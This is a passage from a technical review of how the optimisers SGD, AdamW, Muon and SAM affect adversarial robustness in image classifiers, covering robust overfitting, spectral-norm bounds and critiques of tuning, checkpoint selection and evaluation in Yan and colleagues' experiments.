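Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with mixed attacks and tested it on 2,000 images. At the best checkpoint, SGD had the highest clean accuracy and the highest union accuracy, at 20.2% compared with 16.2% for Muon and 2.5% for AdamW. The researchers suspect that Muon needs more careful tuning at this scale and do not treat the result as final.

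### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is the fall in robust test accuracy that often occurs late in adversarial training. The best and last checkpoints of Yan and colleagues show how much it costs. The table gives ℓ∞ accuracy in per cent at the two checkpoints for networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks:

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8 → 41.7 | 39.6 → 38.6 | 43.9 → 43.7 |
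| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1 → 37.2 | 42.5 → 41.4 | 46.7 → 43.8 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1 → 39.2 | 42.6 → 40.9 | 46.6 → 46.8 |
| ViT-B | 31.0 → 26.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 | 30.4 → 19.9 |
| ViT-L | 34.3 → 25.6 | 12.9 → 6.1 | 31.8 → 23.0 |

Muon lost less robustness than SGD on the convolutional networks but over twice as much on ViT-B. The worst case was mixed training on WideResNet-34-20, where Muon's clean accuracy rose from 76.4% to 86.5% between its best and last checkpoints, but its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, even though training still included ℓ1 attacks. SAM was more stable. On ViT-B with mixed training, its union accuracy rose from 28.0% to 29.0%, while Muon's fell from 27.0% to 19.2%.

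Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that implicit bias, an optimiser's preference for a particular solution, may contribute to robust overfitting. This bias takes effect late in training, when robust overfitting also appears, and it could help or harm robustness depending on whether it suits the attack. In their experiment with the digits 2 and 7, gradient descent showed robust overfitting and sign descent did not. This result is consistent with the idea but does not test it, because they did not measure whether the networks were approaching the margins the theory describes.

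The usual remedy is to stop training early, and Yan and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint by union accuracy on validation data. But when training stops early, the network may be far from the limit the theorems describe. How fast an optimiser reaches a robust solution may then matter more than which solution it would eventually reach. On PreActResNet-18, Muon had about 40% union accuracy after 10 to 15 epochs, when SGD was still between 25% and 35%, though SGD later caught up.

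### The spectral-norm explanation

Under the earlier theorem, training with Muon and weight decay λ ends with weight matrices whose spectral norms are at most 1/λ. Yan and colleagues derive a similar ceiling that holds throughout training. Each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, and adds an update with a spectral norm of at most η(1 + e), where e is the error from approximating the polar factor. The norm therefore cannot rise above (1 + e)/λ unless it starts higher. The product of all the layers' ceilings limits how much a perturbation can change the output.

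The ceiling is far too high to guarantee robustness in practice. With the weight decay of 0.0005 that Yan and colleagues used, it is about 2,200 per layer, whereas the largest norms they measured were between about 1 and 55. In a plain network of ten layers, the ceilings multiply to more than 10³³. Yan and colleagues say that the bound describes stability and is not a usable certificate.

The measured norms do not explain the optimisers' ranking either. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW had the smallest spectral norms but the lowest robust accuracy. SGD often had smaller norms than Muon, including in settings where Muon was more robust. As with the Lipschitz bounds in ordinary training, the norms are hard to interpret without the margins.

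Under the assumptions of Xie and Li's theorem, AdamW with weight decay also limits the spectral norm. Every weight ends between −1/λ and 1/λ, so the spectral norm of a matrix with a rows and b columns is at most √(ab)/λ, which is much higher than Muon's limit. Yan and colleagues found that AdamW had the largest norms of the three optimisers on WideResNet-34-10 and ViT-B, which may help to explain why it was unstable there.

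They also measured the ratio of each matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. On PreActResNet-18, the average ratio stayed near 5 for Muon and SGD but rose to about 50 for AdamW within 30 epochs. The ratio matches the ranking better than the norms do. But they did not vary it while keeping the optimiser fixed, so this is only a correlation among three optimisers that differ in many other ways.

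### Tuning and checkpoint selection

Learning rates may account for some of the differences between optimisers. Yan and colleagues give one initial rate for the convolutional networks, 1.0, and one for the transformers, 0.001. The same rate produces very different step lengths across optimisers, because Muon and AdamW rescale their updates and SGD does not. Yan and colleagues used a smaller rate for AdamW on ViT-L, but they do not describe tuning the rate separately for each optimiser on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, SGD started at 1.0, and Muon and AdamW at 0.0001.

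The SGD results also suggest that the settings did not suit every network. After ℓ∞ training, SGD's best ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 45.8% to 41.1% as the convolutional networks grew from 11 million to 193 million parameters. If better settings reversed this decline, Muon's lead on the wide networks could shrink or disappear. Each figure also appears to come from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

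Checkpoint selection strongly affects some comparisons. Yan and colleagues chose the "best" checkpoint by ℓ∞ robustness, even for networks trained on other attacks. For WideResNet-34-10 trained with SGD on ℓ1 attacks, this rule selected a checkpoint with 33.3% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, although the same run ended at 51.0%. Muon's lead in ℓ1 accuracy is 20 percentage points at the best checkpoints but 7 at the last ones. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the selection may introduce bias.

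Yan and colleagues' additional attacks provide less independent confirmation than they seem to. For WideResNet-34-10, they report accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks, as 46.71% for Muon, 44.11% for SGD and 42.47% for AdamW. These figures match their main ℓ∞ results to the second decimal place, which would be unlikely if the two sets came from separate evaluations with different attacks. Attacks with 100 steps left Muon's accuracy at 48.8% or higher, so they were weaker than the main evaluation. Yan and colleagues also tested the robust networks on adversarial images generated against an ordinary network. Muon's final network, trained on ℓ∞ attacks, classified 83.4% of the ℓ∞ examples correctly, close to its clean accuracy of 86.0%, and its lead over SGD was about the same as on clean images.
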